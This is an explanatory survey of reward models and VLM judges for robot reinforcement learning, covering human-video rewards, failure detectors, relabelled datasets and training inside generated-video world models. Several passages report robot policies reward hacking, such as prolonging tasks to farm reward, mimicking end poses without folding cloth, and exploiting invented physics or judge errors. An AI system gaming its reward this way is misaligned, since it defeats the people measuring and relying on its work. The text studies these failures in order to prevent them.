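Choosing between the judges by their accuracy on held-out videos would have favored the wrong one. The robot-only judge was right 99% of the time, compared with 89% for the judge trained with 12 human tasks. But the robot-only judge had an easier test, because it only had to compare robot videos of three tasks in familiar scenes.

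Training on some robot video also seems to help. Concept2Robot, an earlier system, uses a classifier trained only on human videos from Something-Something. It averaged more than 20 points below DVD in simulation and succeeded in 4 of 20 trials on the real door. Cutting DVD's robot demonstrations from 120 per task to 20 lowered its performance only a little. Concept2Robot differs from DVD in other ways, though, since it sorts single videos into 174 categories instead of comparing pairs. And *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (2022) describes a reward learned without any robot data that sped up RL on several simulated tasks, compared with a reward given only on completion.

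### Hands, grippers and misjudgement

In nearly every video of a person opening a microwave, the hand's motion and the door swinging open occur together, so a network can learn to recognise the task from either. A judge that has learned the hand's motion may report success when a robot's gripper follows the same path but misses the handle. It may also fail to recognise success when the gripper opens the door in a way that no hand would.

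*Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (2023) measures part of this problem. The researchers trained a network on about 1,000 clips of people opening drawers, cupboards and fridges to estimate from a single image how far the task had got. They tested it on 25 recordings of the same tasks done with a reacher-grabber, a hand-held tool with a claw at the end. They measured the rank correlation between the network's estimates and the order of the frames, where 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.558 on the raw images. It rose to 0.605 when the researchers used another network to paint the hand or claw out of every image, and to 0.614 when they also added a green dot to mark where the hand or claw had been. The dot presumably helped because the position of a hand relative to a drawer is useful even when the hand's appearance is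 misleading.

These gains are modest, and the test measures only how well the network puts the frames of each recording in order. It doesn't show whether the network would give a failed attempt a low score.

*Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild* (2022) proposed painting both the person and the robot out of the video, on the grounds that the effect on the surroundings matters more than how the body moved. *VIEW* (2024) built its own version of this system, but the painting network left parts of the robot visible in several frames, even after extra training on 400 images of that robot. The system rewarded exploration according to how much the frames differed, so the visible parts of the robot produced high rewards while the object stayed still. The robot often settled on positions far from the object. When it did grasp the object, finishing the task earned little more reward than the grasp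 alone, and it often learned to pick things up and stop there. The original system had worked on similar tasks, but the failure of this version shows how incomplete removal can create new errors for a robot to exploit.

Other researchers compare task progress or object movement. *XIRL* (2021) aligns videos of demonstrators with different bodies by how far each has progressed through the task, although it tested the resulting policies only in simulation. *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (2024) tracks points on the object in one human video and rewards a robot hand for moving the object the same way. With this reward, a four-fingered hand learned to open a music box in about an hour of practice.

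### Predicting how the object should move

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction*, extend the tracking idea from one video to a large collection of egocentric video, which is filmed from the person's own viewpoint, usually with a head-mounted camera. For each task, they gathered clips with a matching label from two public collections, Ego4D and Epic Kitchens. They used existing vision models to find the relevant object in each clip and track a grid of points across the image. Because the camera moves with the person's head, they subtracted the average motion of the background. They then trained a network to predict where each point on the object would be in the next frame.

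To score a robot's attempt, the software compares the predicted direction of each point with the direction in which it actually moved. Each point's score is the cosine of the angle between the two, or zero if the cosine is negative. A point that moves in the predicted direction scores 1, one that is 60 degrees off scores 0.5, and one that moves at right angles or backwards scores 0. The software combines these scores into a reward between 0 and 1 for each step. If the robot pulls at the air beside the microwave, the door doesn't move and the reward is zero.

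Verghese and Atkeson call this modelling human preferences, where a preference is whatever people in the videos tended to do next. The method does not use human comparisons of clips, which OpenAI used for its simulated robot hand.

A robot exploited even this reward. Completing the task ended the attempt, so the robot avoided completing it and kept handling the object to collect more reward. Suppose each step earned 0.6. A robot that opened the door in 50 steps would collect 30, while one that kept handling the door for 150 steps would collect 90. The researchers fixed this by subtracting 1 from every step's reward. The totals then become −20 and −60, so finishing quickly is better. The fault was in how the rewards added up over an attempt, not in how the judge interpreted the motion.

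#### Results in simulation and on a real arm

All the policies started by imitating a few demonstrations, and RL then added small corrections. The main comparison was with VIP, an earlier reward model that also learned from first-person human video. VIP scores an image by how close it is to a picture of the finished task, and it learned this measure of closeness from the order of frames in the videos.

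Verghese and Atkeson tested two tasks in simulation, with eight runs per method. On opening a cabinet, their reward, VIP and a hand-written formula based on the exact state of the scene did about equally well. On opening a microwave, their reward clearly beat VIP and stayed close to the formula. They also tried RoboReward, the VLM judge by Lee and colleagues, on the microwave task. Policies trained with it did better than those rewarded only for true success, but worse than those trained with any of the step-by-step rewards. RoboReward gives only one grade per attempt, so these differences may reflect how often the policy got feedback more than how accurate each judge was. Verghese and Atkeson suggest using RoboReward together with their own reward.

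On a real Franka arm, each policy started from 10 demonstrations and practised for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. Each success rate below is an average over three training runs, with 20 trials each.

| Task | Before RL | Trained with VIP | Trained with motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 23% | 77% |
| Fold cloth | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 22% | 57% |

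Training with VIP made the robot worse at all three tasks, and the recordings suggest why. In one run of the cloth task, the robot learned to move its gripper straight to its final position above the opposite corner without grasping the first corner. The picture of the finished task showed the gripper there, so the robot matched that position without folding the cloth. In a failed microwave attempt, the gripper missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP still gave this attempt some reward, while the motion-prediction reward gave none.

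The comparison favours the newer method because Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate network for each task, whereas VIP is a single model that covers many tasks. The results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points on the microwave task. But removing the step that singles out the relevant object made the reward noisier and slowed learning in simulation, which supports the idea that focusing on the object is what helps.

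A judge that watches the object can still be wrong. According to the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), an object can move as predicted in an attempt that still fails, and tracking errors or an unusual but valid way of doing the task can also change the reward. For example, a robot that swings the microwave door most of the way open and then lets it fall shut still earns reward for most of the swing.

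### Adding the robot's own failures

Videos of people contain few failures and don't show the particular ways a given robot fails. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained their models on human video, then trained them further on a robot's successes and failures. Besides the policy, they trained a dynamics model, which predicts what the scene will look like after a series of actions, and a progress model (their "value model"), which scores how close a scene is to success.

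The progress model learns from the final outcome of each recording. The target for a scene is

γ^(steps remaining) × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ were 0.99, a scene 50 steps before a success would have a target of 0.61, and a scene 50 steps before a failure would have −0.61. A recording that ends in success can only supply positive targets, so a model needs failures to learn what a negative score looks like.

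Training began with about one million samples of human video. The robot then spent three hours trying simple actions by itself, such as closing a drawer. It made about 400 attempts and succeeded in 73% of them, leaving roughly 110 failures. The researchers used this data to adapt the dynamics and progress models, but not the policy. For each test task, the policy then learned from 25 demonstrations and practiced in two rounds of 20 attempts each.

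After each round, the system looks for better actions at the points where the robot went wrong. It finds a similar moment in a successful attempt and uses it to steer the policy towards several alternative actions. The dynamics model predicts the result of each action, so the robot doesn't have to try them out. The progress model then scores the predictions, and the action with the highest score becomes a new training example for the policy.

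Across seven real tasks on two robots, the average success rate rose from 40% to 81%. On the five tasks done by a Stretch mobile robot, such as putting socks in a drawer or taking a drink out of a microwave, it rose from 41.3% to 85.3%. On the two done by a Franka arm, it rose from 36.7% to 70%.

### How much of the gain came from judging

The researchers used only the five Stretch tasks to test what each part of the system contributes. Every version in this table except the first learned from the same practice attempts, and each figure comes from 75 trials.

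| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 41.3% |
| Practice attempts, no corrected actions | 62.7% |
| Corrected actions with the lowest score | 48.0% |
| Corrected actions picked at random | 52.0% |
| Corrected actions picked by a general VLM | 64.0% |
| Corrected actions with the highest score | 85.3% |

Practice without corrected actions accounted for 21 of the 44 percentage points gained, and corrected actions added the other 23. The gain from corrections depended on good judging. When the system picked from the same alternatives at random, the policy did worse than with no corrections, and a general VLM's choices barely helped. Picking the highest-scoring alternative beat picking at random by 33 points, but part of that gap is the harm done by bad corrections.

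The dynamics and progress models both contributed to the half of the gain that came from scored corrections, because the progress model scores scenes that the dynamics model predicts. No experiment cleanly separates their contributions. The progress model also contributed to the other half, since its scores helped mark which recorded actions the policy should favour.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also checked the scores against real outcomes. They returned the robot to 30 situations where it had failed and had it try three of the proposed corrections in each. The robot then completed the task in 19 of the 30 situations after the highest-scoring correction, 10 after the middle one and one after the lowest. Higher-scoring corrections succeeded more often, but even the highest-scoring ones failed more than a third of the time.

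In one comparison, pretraining on human video raised the system's success rate more through the policy than through the dynamics and progress models used for judging. With all three models pretrained on robot recordings instead, the final success rate was 61.3%. Switching only the dynamics and progress models to human video raised it by 8 points, to 69.3%, and switching the policy as well raised it by another 16, to 85.3%. Each version had 75 trials, so the 8-point difference amounts to six trials and could be chance.

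The robot's own experience seems to have mattered more for judging. When the researchers skipped the 400 initial attempts, which took three hours and trained only the dynamics and progress models, final success fell from 85.3% to 65.3%. Those attempts included both successes and failures, so the experiment doesn't show how much the failures alone contributed.

People labelled every attempt as a success or failure, and the progress model played no part in that decision. The project page, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (2026), describes the improvement as happening "without human intervention", which here means that nobody corrected the robot's actions. People still reset the scene. Each round retrained the progress model using the human labels, which limited how far the policy could drift towards the model's errors.

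In eight of the failed attempts that the researchers examined, the robot had changed the scene so much that it could no longer complete the task. The system should have proposed no corrections for these attempts, but 18% of their frames passed all its checks and went into training, where they made up about 7% of the corrected actions.

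## Failures made in a simulator and attempts played out in generated video

Chen, Zhang and colleagues needed three hours of robot time to collect about 110 failures. A simulator can produce thousands of failures and label each one automatically from its stored object positions.

A newer kind of simulation in robotics uses a *world model*, a neural network that generates video of what would happen if a robot took certain actions. Nobody has to build the scene by hand, but the network outputs only pictures, with no stored positions to check. A judge therefore has to watch the video and label whether the robot did the task, whereas a physics simulator can supply such labels itself, and they can be used to train a judge.

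### Breaking successful runs on purpose

Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, used a physics simulator to train a VLM that detects failures and explains them. They started from successful demonstrations in RLBench, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. RLBench stores each demonstration as a series of keyframes, the poses that the gripper has to pass through. A program called FailGen changes the keyframes to produce seven types of failure:

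| Type of failure | What FailGen changes |
|---|---|
| No grasp | The gripper reaches the object but doesn't close |
| Slip | The gripper lets go shortly after grasping |
| Wrong position | A keyframe moves along one of the three axes |
| Wrong rotation | The gripper arrives at the wrong angle |
| Missing rotation | The gripper leaves out a turn that the task needs |
| Wrong order | The robot carries a cube to a drawer before opening it |
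| Wrong object | The robot makes the right movements on a different object |

FailGen tries each type of failure at every keyframe and uses the simulator's success check to find the settings that cause the task to fail, since some changes are presumably too small to spoil it. The labels therefore reflect what happened in the simulator, even though a person chose the types of failure.

This produced about 49,000 pairs of images and questions from 79 tasks. Each image is a grid, with a row for each camera and a column for each keyframe so far. The question is whether the robot completed the current step and, if not, why. A typical answer is that the gripper rotated by the wrong angle.

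Duan and colleagues then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model using the training recipe of LLaVA-v1.5, an open VLM. They kept the image encoder fixed and updated the language model and the layers connecting the two. To preserve the model's general knowledge, they added 665,000 ordinary conversations about images and 100,000 examples of locating objects to the training data.

The table shows how often each model answered the yes-or-no part correctly. None of the test tasks in the first row appeared in AHA's training data. The second row uses a different simulator, and the third uses recordings of a real UR5 arm from the RoboFail dataset.

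| Test | LLaVA-v1.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with five examples | AHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New RLBench tasks | 8% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| ManiSkill simulator | 2% | 69% | 97% | 100% |
| Real robot (RoboFail) | 0% | 55% | 57% | 64% |

The failures AHA was trained on all came from simulation, yet it scored highest on the real recordings in RoboFail. Its lead was small. The RoboFail scores are all consistent with a test of 56 questions, and if the test was that size, AHA answered four more correctly than GPT-4o did with examples.

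LLaVA's scores are also suspicious, because guessing on an evenly split yes-or-no test gives about 50%. A score of zero could mean that the model answered in the wrong format, or that every attempt was a failure and the model always said yes. On a test containing only failures, a model can score 100% by always saying no. The real episodes that *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) took from the project behind RoboFail are all failures. AHA's scores may therefore measure how well it catches failures but not how often it rejects a success.

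### Using explanations to rewrite a reward

Duan and colleagues did not use AHA's verdicts directly as a reward. They added AHA to Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward as a program that reads the simulator's state. In their version, the steps are:

1. The language model writes a reward program.
2. RL trains a policy on it in the simulator.
3. AHA looks at the trained policy's attempts and explains why they failed.
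4. The language model uses the explanations and the training statistics to revise the program.

On five tasks, policies succeeded about 22 percentage points more often with AHA's explanations than with GPT-4o's. The tests used one initial program and allowed two sessions of calls to the language model.

This arrangement limits reward hacking because the policy never receives AHA's verdicts as reward, so RL cannot train it to exploit AHA's errors. A wrong explanation can still lead to a worse reward program, and the policy can exploit a badly written one, as the simulated arm did when it flipped the red Lego block. AHA may then detect and describe the behaviour in the next round.

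AHA also helped in two systems that do not use RL. In one that plans robot movements, replacing GPT-4o with AHA raised the success rate by 36.7 percentage points, or 11 more successes in 30 trials. In the other, which checks each step before starting the next, the gain over GPT-4V averaged 5 percentage points. AHA's explanations stay close to the seven types of failure in its training data, which Duan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They suggest also running large pretrained policies in simulation and collecting their failures, which would include types that nobody had listed.

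### Changing the instruction instead of the recording

Simulated images look different from real ones, so Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, made failures from both simulated and real recordings. In the RLBench simulator, they spoiled individual steps much as FailGen does. Their real images came from BridgeData V2, a collection of robot-arm recordings, and they could not rerun the robot with a changed movement. They considered editing the images but judged that current image editors do not reproduce physics reliably enough.

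Some of the failures came from keeping the images in the real recordings and having a language model change the instruction. For example, a recording of a robot putting a carrot on a plate becomes a failure if the instruction is to put it in a bowl. The others came from keeping the instruction and replacing the final image with the starting image, so that the robot appears to have achieved nothing. Swapping the first and last images created extra successes by turning, for example, a recording of opening a drawer into one of closing it.

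Both methods leave clues that real failures lack. When a robot tries and fails to grasp a carrot, its arm usually ends up somewhere new and the carrot may have moved, whereas an example with the same image at the start and end shows no change. An attempt paired with the wrong instruction shows a robot competently doing a different task. These examples include few near misses on real images, so near misses have to come from the simulated half of the data.

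The dataset has about 36,000 examples, split evenly between successes and failures. Besides completed steps, it includes written plans for the robot, some with a missing or misplaced step. Pacaud and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL3-8B, an open VLM, to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. To show what each source contributed, they trained separate versions, each on a single source. The table gives accuracy averaged over judging steps and plans, except for RoboVQA, where it covers only steps because RoboVQA has no plans.

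| Training data | New simulated tasks | New Bridge recordings | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65% | 69% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated only | 82% | 70% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Real only | 65% | 86% | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 85% | 88% | 78% | 83% | 85% |

The last three columns are real test sets from outside the training sources. Their average is 71% without fine-tuning, 69% after training on simulated failures and 72% after training on altered real recordings from Bridge. Training on both raises it to 82%. The combination may have worked because the simulation supplied realistic mistakes and Bridge supplied realistic images. Some of the gain may also come from quantity, since the combined set has about 31,000 training examples, compared with 18,000 from simulation and 13,000 from Bridge.

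Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the dataset has the same name. GPT-4o scored 55% on RoboFail in Duan and colleagues' tests. In Pacaud and colleagues' tests, it scored 80% on RoboFail's completed steps, and Guardian scored 86%. On a broader collection that Navasardyan and colleagues assembled, Guardian's balanced accuracy was 0.63, below GPT-4o's 0.69.

Pacaud and colleagues also used the judge to trigger retries on a real robot, which put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. The robot could retry up to three times if the judge reported a failure. In half the trials, a person interfered by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one.

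| Judge | Undisturbed trials | Disturbed trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B without fine-tuning | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Even a poor judge helps when something has gone wrong, because the robot gets to try again. In undisturbed trials, the judge without fine-tuning seems to have made the robot perform slightly worse, although a difference of six trials could be due to chance. A judge that wrongly reports a failure can make the robot redo a finished step and ruin it.

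### A simulator made of video

A physics simulator needs a model of every object in the scene, including its shape, weight and friction. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma et al., 2025) replaces the simulator with a world model that needs only one photograph to start. The network has 609 million parameters and learned from recordings of real robots paired with the robots' actions. It generates each new frame from recent frames and the policy's next action. The policy uses the new frame to choose another action, and the process repeats.

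Because each generated frame becomes part of the input for later ones, mistakes can build up. Quevedo and colleagues found that the robot's movements looked right but its effects on objects were less reliable. In one video an orange disappeared, in another an object turned into a different one, and in a third a stove began to glow before the gripper turned it on. They suggest that the training videos contain far more frames of the gripper moving than of it touching anything.

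Navasardyan and colleagues wanted to estimate how often a policy succeeds without running it on a robot, so they had GPT-4o judge whether the policy succeeded in each generated video. They tested GPT-4o on videos with known outcomes, some from the LIBERO simulator and some from a real robot dataset called RT-1. It rarely judged a failed attempt successful, and its balanced accuracy on RT-1 was 0.89. It did much worse with an earlier prompt that showed only the first and last frames, with accuracy between 59% and 83% on four groups of LIBERO tasks.

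The GPT-4o prompt in the first version of the paper also included an instruction to ignore the identity of objects when the video was too blurry. If the task was to put a certain item in a basket, putting any item in the basket could count. This is sensible for blurry video, but it turns every such wrong-object failure into a success. Training a policy on these verdicts would not teach it which object the instruction named.

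A network that judges recorded video accurately can still misestimate a policy's success rate, because the generated video can be wrong. Quevedo and colleagues tested this in the first version of their paper with the policy OpenVLA in LIBERO, where the simulator's state gives the true success rate. Some of the world model's training data came from this policy. They then added random noise to the policy's actions so that it behaved in ways the world model had not seen.

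| Policy and tasks | True success rate | World model and judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA with a little noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with more noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with the most noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The estimates were too low for the familiar policy and far too high for the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the world model is more likely to generate false successes when the actions are unusual. With a little noise, half of the generated attempts were judged successful, but only 9% of attempts in the simulator succeeded. If only 9% of the generated attempts had deserved to pass, at least 41 of every 50 passes, or 82%, would have been wrong.

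Policies with less noise still scored higher, so the ranking was correct, which can be enough for choosing between policies. In the final version, Quevedo and colleagues compared the estimates with real trials on 17 tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 70.6% of real trials and an estimated 67.4% of generated ones, and the estimates for two weaker policies were also within four points of their real success rates. Across individual tasks, the correlation was 0.78. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, which describes a later system with a more detailed scoring guide for the judge, reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world ranking of eight policies.

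But these policies had not been trained against the world model. The 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that such agreement depends on which policies researchers test, and that the system may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video. RL tends to produce such policies.

### Training a policy inside the video

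Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, took that step and used WorldGym as a place for a policy to practise. They started with a policy that had already learned by imitation from BridgeData V2. Training then repeats this loop:

1. The software picks a starting image and an instruction, such as to put a carrot on a plate.
2. The policy makes eight separate attempts in the world model, each up to 40 steps long.
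3. GPT-4o watches every third frame of each attempt and gives a verdict of 1 or 0.
4. An RL algorithm called GRPO makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

GRPO decides how strongly to reinforce an attempt by comparing it with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts receive a 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46. The two successes each get an advantage of about 1.6, and the six failures each get about −0.5. If only one attempt receives a 1, its advantage is about 2.5. If all eight receive the same verdict, the software discards the group because there is nothing to compare.

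This makes a rare false positive especially harmful. If all eight attempts fail and the judge gets every verdict right, the policy learns nothing from the group. But if the judge wrongly passes one, that attempt gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. Hard tasks will produce many groups in which every attempt fails early in training.

The prompt may also make GPT-4o more lenient, because it includes a warning that a video model generated the frames and that they may contain artifacts. The warning is needed to keep GPT-4o from failing an attempt because of a flickering table, but it might also lead GPT-4o to treat an object jumping into the gripper as a harmless artifact.

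#### Results on real robots

Training took one to two days on four H200 processors. Sharma and colleagues then tested the policy on real WidowX arms through AutoEval, a public facility that runs and scores trials automatically. They compared it with the starting policy, a policy trained to imitate generated attempts that a VLM had approved, and a policy trained by RL in SIMPLER, a physics simulator with copies of the test scenes.

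| Task | Starting policy | Imitating approved videos | RL in SIMPLER | RL in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Eggplant into blue sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Eggplant into yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 29.3% | 45% | 67.5% |

RL in the world model more than doubled the average success rate, although the policy had not practised the four test tasks. This is strong evidence that the rewards were useful. AutoEval also uses a classifier to score attempts, and Navasardyan and colleagues point out that its developers compared the whole system with human evaluation but did not test the classifier separately. However, the policy never trained on AutoEval's scores, so it could not have learned to exploit them.

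Other results are less independent, because Sharma and colleagues measured them inside the same world model, with a VLM again judging success. Adding distracting objects to the starting images raised success from 74% to 78%, and adding new instructions raised it to 81%. The scores would also have risen if the policies had learned to exploit the world model or the VLM.

Training the policy from the starting images of the four real test scenes raised its success at closing the drawer from 62% to 100%. Its performance on other tasks generally fell because it had adapted too closely to this one.

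### How the errors combine

In ordinary RL with a judge, a failure earns reward only if the judge passes it. In a world model, it can also earn reward because the video shows a success that would not have happened on a real robot. Let h be the share of real failures that the video turns into successes. If the judge passes 90% of videos that show a success and 10% of those that show a failure, the share of real failures that earn reward is

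0.9h + 0.1(1 − h).

If the generated video shows success in 20% of the attempts that would really fail (h = 0.2), 26% of failures earn reward, compared with 10% if the video were always right. If it also shows failure in 30% of the attempts that would really succeed, 66% of successes earn reward. For a policy that would really succeed in 10% of 1,000 attempts, 66 successes and 234 failures then earn reward, so 78% of the rewards go to failures, compared with 50% for the same judge with real video.

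These figures assume fixed error rates, but RL can raise them in several ways:

- The policy can exploit the judge. The video correctly shows an eggplant beside the basket, and the judge says it is inside.
- The policy can exploit the world model. The gripper closes next to the eggplant, and the next frame shows the eggplant in its grip. The judge is right about the video, but the grasp would fail on a real robot.
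- It can exploit both. The eggplant vanishes near the basket, and the judge assumes that it fell in.

A better judge helps with the first and perhaps the third, but not with the second. In the formula, a perfect judge still rewards 20% of failures when h = 0.2. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran WorldGym's tests with Claude Opus 5.5 in place of GPT-4o. Opus 5.5 may detect details that GPT-4o misses, but if an invented grasp looks convincing, the correct answer to the prompt's question is still yes.

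A person watching the generated videos can spot the judge's mistakes and some obvious failures of physics. Detecting a grasp that looks convincing but would not have happened requires running the same actions on a real robot or in a trusted simulator. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for simulated tasks, in which policies train with a learned world model and a learned reward model, and the original simulator then measures their true success.

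Reward hacking with a judge of this type has already happened without generated video. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot trained on the verdicts of an unmodified VLM collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

The policy in World-Gymnast did improve on real robots, probably because it stayed out of situations where the generated video is least reliable. It started out fairly competent, its attempts were short, and the scenes were close to the world model's training data. The low estimates for the familiar policy in LIBERO also suggest that, close to its training data, a world model produces more false failures than false successes, and false failures are less harmful.

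One remedy is to keep correcting the world model, much as VICE keeps retraining its classifier. Sharma and colleagues collected about 100 real attempts on each of the four tasks and trained the world model further on them. A policy trained in the updated model closed the drawer in 95% of real trials, up from 62%. Real attempts also show the results of the actions the current policy favours, so this should remove some invented successes, but it requires more trials on the robot. Sharma and colleagues leave better reward models and the prevention of reward hacking to future work. They say that policies trained this way need rigorous safety checks before use because they may exploit invented physics.

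### The case for going back to physics

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow the path of language models, which first learned to imitate text and then improved through RL on problems such as mathematics and coding, where the reward depends on the final answer. Vedder argues that RL is the missing stage for robots, because models trained by imitation are still unreliable and people cannot keep correcting them by hand for every new task. Vedder is confident that the approach that succeeds will be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which researchers rebuild real scenes in a conventional physics simulator, train the policy there and return it to the real robot.

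If this worked, RL would not need a learned judge for most of its rewards, because the simulator could check each attempt exactly. A policy could not earn reward by blocking a camera or making an eggplant vanish from a generated frame.

The comparison with SIMPLER is some evidence against Vedder's prediction, because SIMPLER was built to match real scenes. The policy trained in SIMPLER had practised in copies of the test scenes and still did worse than the world-model policy on three of the four real tasks. But the comparison was not clean, because SIMPLER's weaker results may reflect the reward formula as much as the physics simulation. The starting policy rarely succeeded in SIMPLER, so Sharma and colleagues added partial rewards. At each step, the robot earned 0.1 for each of five grasping and lifting conditions it met, and success earned 1. If success was rewarded only once, a robot that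 lifted the eggplant and held it for 20 steps could earn up to 10 points without putting it anywhere. Verghese and Atkeson's robot exploited a similar flaw when it kept handling an object to collect more reward.

Even with exact positions from the simulator, somebody has to write a success check for each task, which is easy for a closed drawer and much harder for a neatly folded cloth or a tidy table. A language model could write many of these checks, as in Eureka, but then a judge such as AHA becomes useful for spotting checks that reward the wrong behaviour. A policy can also exploit errors in the simulated physics. For example, if simulated friction is too high, a weak grip may hold in the simulator but slip on the real robot.

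Vedder's approach would also leave most of the judge's uses outside training unchanged. A robot in a real kitchen has no simulator state to consult when it decides whether to try again, and researchers checking whether a policy has transferred to the real world need someone or something to grade the attempts. The judge's mistakes would still matter there, but a policy trained only on the simulator's checks would have had no chance to learn to exploit them.

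## RoboReward: turning successful recordings into examples of failure

In World-Gymnast, GPT-4o judged attempts by answering a question about each video. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of this approach. The researchers turned each task into a question, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?", and fine-tuned Flamingo, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, to answer yes or no from an eight-frame clip.

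Du and colleagues tested a robot arm on six tasks, inserting and removing gears of three sizes. They compared their single VLM with six small image classifiers, each built for one task. From the usual camera angle, the classifiers had a balanced accuracy of 97% to 99% and the VLM 82% to 96%. When the images came from a camera on the other side, the classifiers fell to between 51% and 86%, while the VLM scored 76% to 91%. In a simulated house, the VLM's balanced accuracy on tasks missing from its training was only 59%, compared with 50% for a specialised network. Du and colleagues warned that anyone planning to use such a model as a reward should first study its errors and the risk of reward hacking.

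People labelled each of about 100,000 gear recordings for all six tasks, so the same recording could be a success for the small gear and a failure for the large one. RoboReward also relies on a recording being a success for one task and a failure for another, but it produces its examples of failure automatically.

### Making failures out of successes

Lee and colleagues wanted one judge for many robots and tasks, but RoboArena's real failures covered only one robot platform. They therefore made more examples of failure from successful recordings in Open X-Embodiment, using at most 1,200 recordings from each of its component datasets to avoid repetition.

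One method, *counterfactual relabelling*, keeps the video and changes the instruction. Suppose a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, the same video shows partial progress, because the robot did pick up and move the pepper. If the instruction is to clean the pot, it shows no progress at all. The software produces these instructions in four steps:

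1. GPT-5 mini looks at one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. GPT-5 mini plans four tasks that the video fails to complete, from a total failure to a near success.
3. Qwen3, a small language model, writes an instruction for each.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and their scores against the video. If they are inconsistent, the software generates new ones.

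Pacaud and colleagues also changed instructions to train Guardian, but their examples were simply successes or failures. Lee and colleagues' examples have grades.

The other method, *negative clipping*, keeps the instruction and cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point. If the pepper video stops while the gripper is still carrying the pepper towards the pot, the task is only partly done. GPT-5 mini checks the scores of these clips too.

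All the scores follow the same scale, which grades the final state:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the task has changed |
| 2 | There is a small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | Only one minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | The task is fully done |

The instructions for GPT-5 mini's check are inconsistent about wrong-object failures. One line gives handling the wrong object as an example of a score of 1, while another lists it among the errors that deserve a 3. A third tells GPT-5 mini to reject an example if the main object in the instruction doesn't match the one in the video. If GPT-5 mini applied the third rule literally, it rejected many of the examples that could have taught the judge to notice a wrong object.

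As with Guardian's relabelled recordings, neither kind of example shows a robot making a mistake. Examples of slips and missed grasps have to come mainly from RoboArena, which supplied 16% of the training examples. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that judges need recordings of real bad behaviour. They found that three leading robot reward models gave too much reward to unsafe actions, poor execution and shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task. They attribute this to a shortage of negative examples.

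The finished dataset has 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for choosing between versions of the judge and 2,831 for testing. No task description appears in more than one of these sets. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, to score videos. The resulting judges, RoboReward 4B and 8B, have 4 and 8 billion parameters.

A person also checked each example in the test set, RoboRewardBench, and discarded those whose scores looked wrong. The person could see GPT-5 mini's explanation of each score while deciding, which may have made it easier to agree with the score. Discarding disputed examples removes some of the hardest cases, so the benchmark is probably easier than grading an unfiltered set of robot attempts.

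### Accuracy on the benchmark

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy by *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average distance between the judge's score and the correct one:

MAE = (|p_1 − r_1| + |p_2 − r_2| + … + |p_N − r_N|) / N.

Here p is the judge's score for an attempt, r is the correct score, and N is the number of attempts. A judge that gives a 4 to an attempt that deserves a 5, and a 3 to one that deserves a 1, has errors of 1 and 2, so its MAE is 1.5. If all five scores were equally common, a useless judge that gave every attempt a 3 would have an MAE of 1.2.

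The table shows seven of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested. Lower is better.

| Model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B without fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B without fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |

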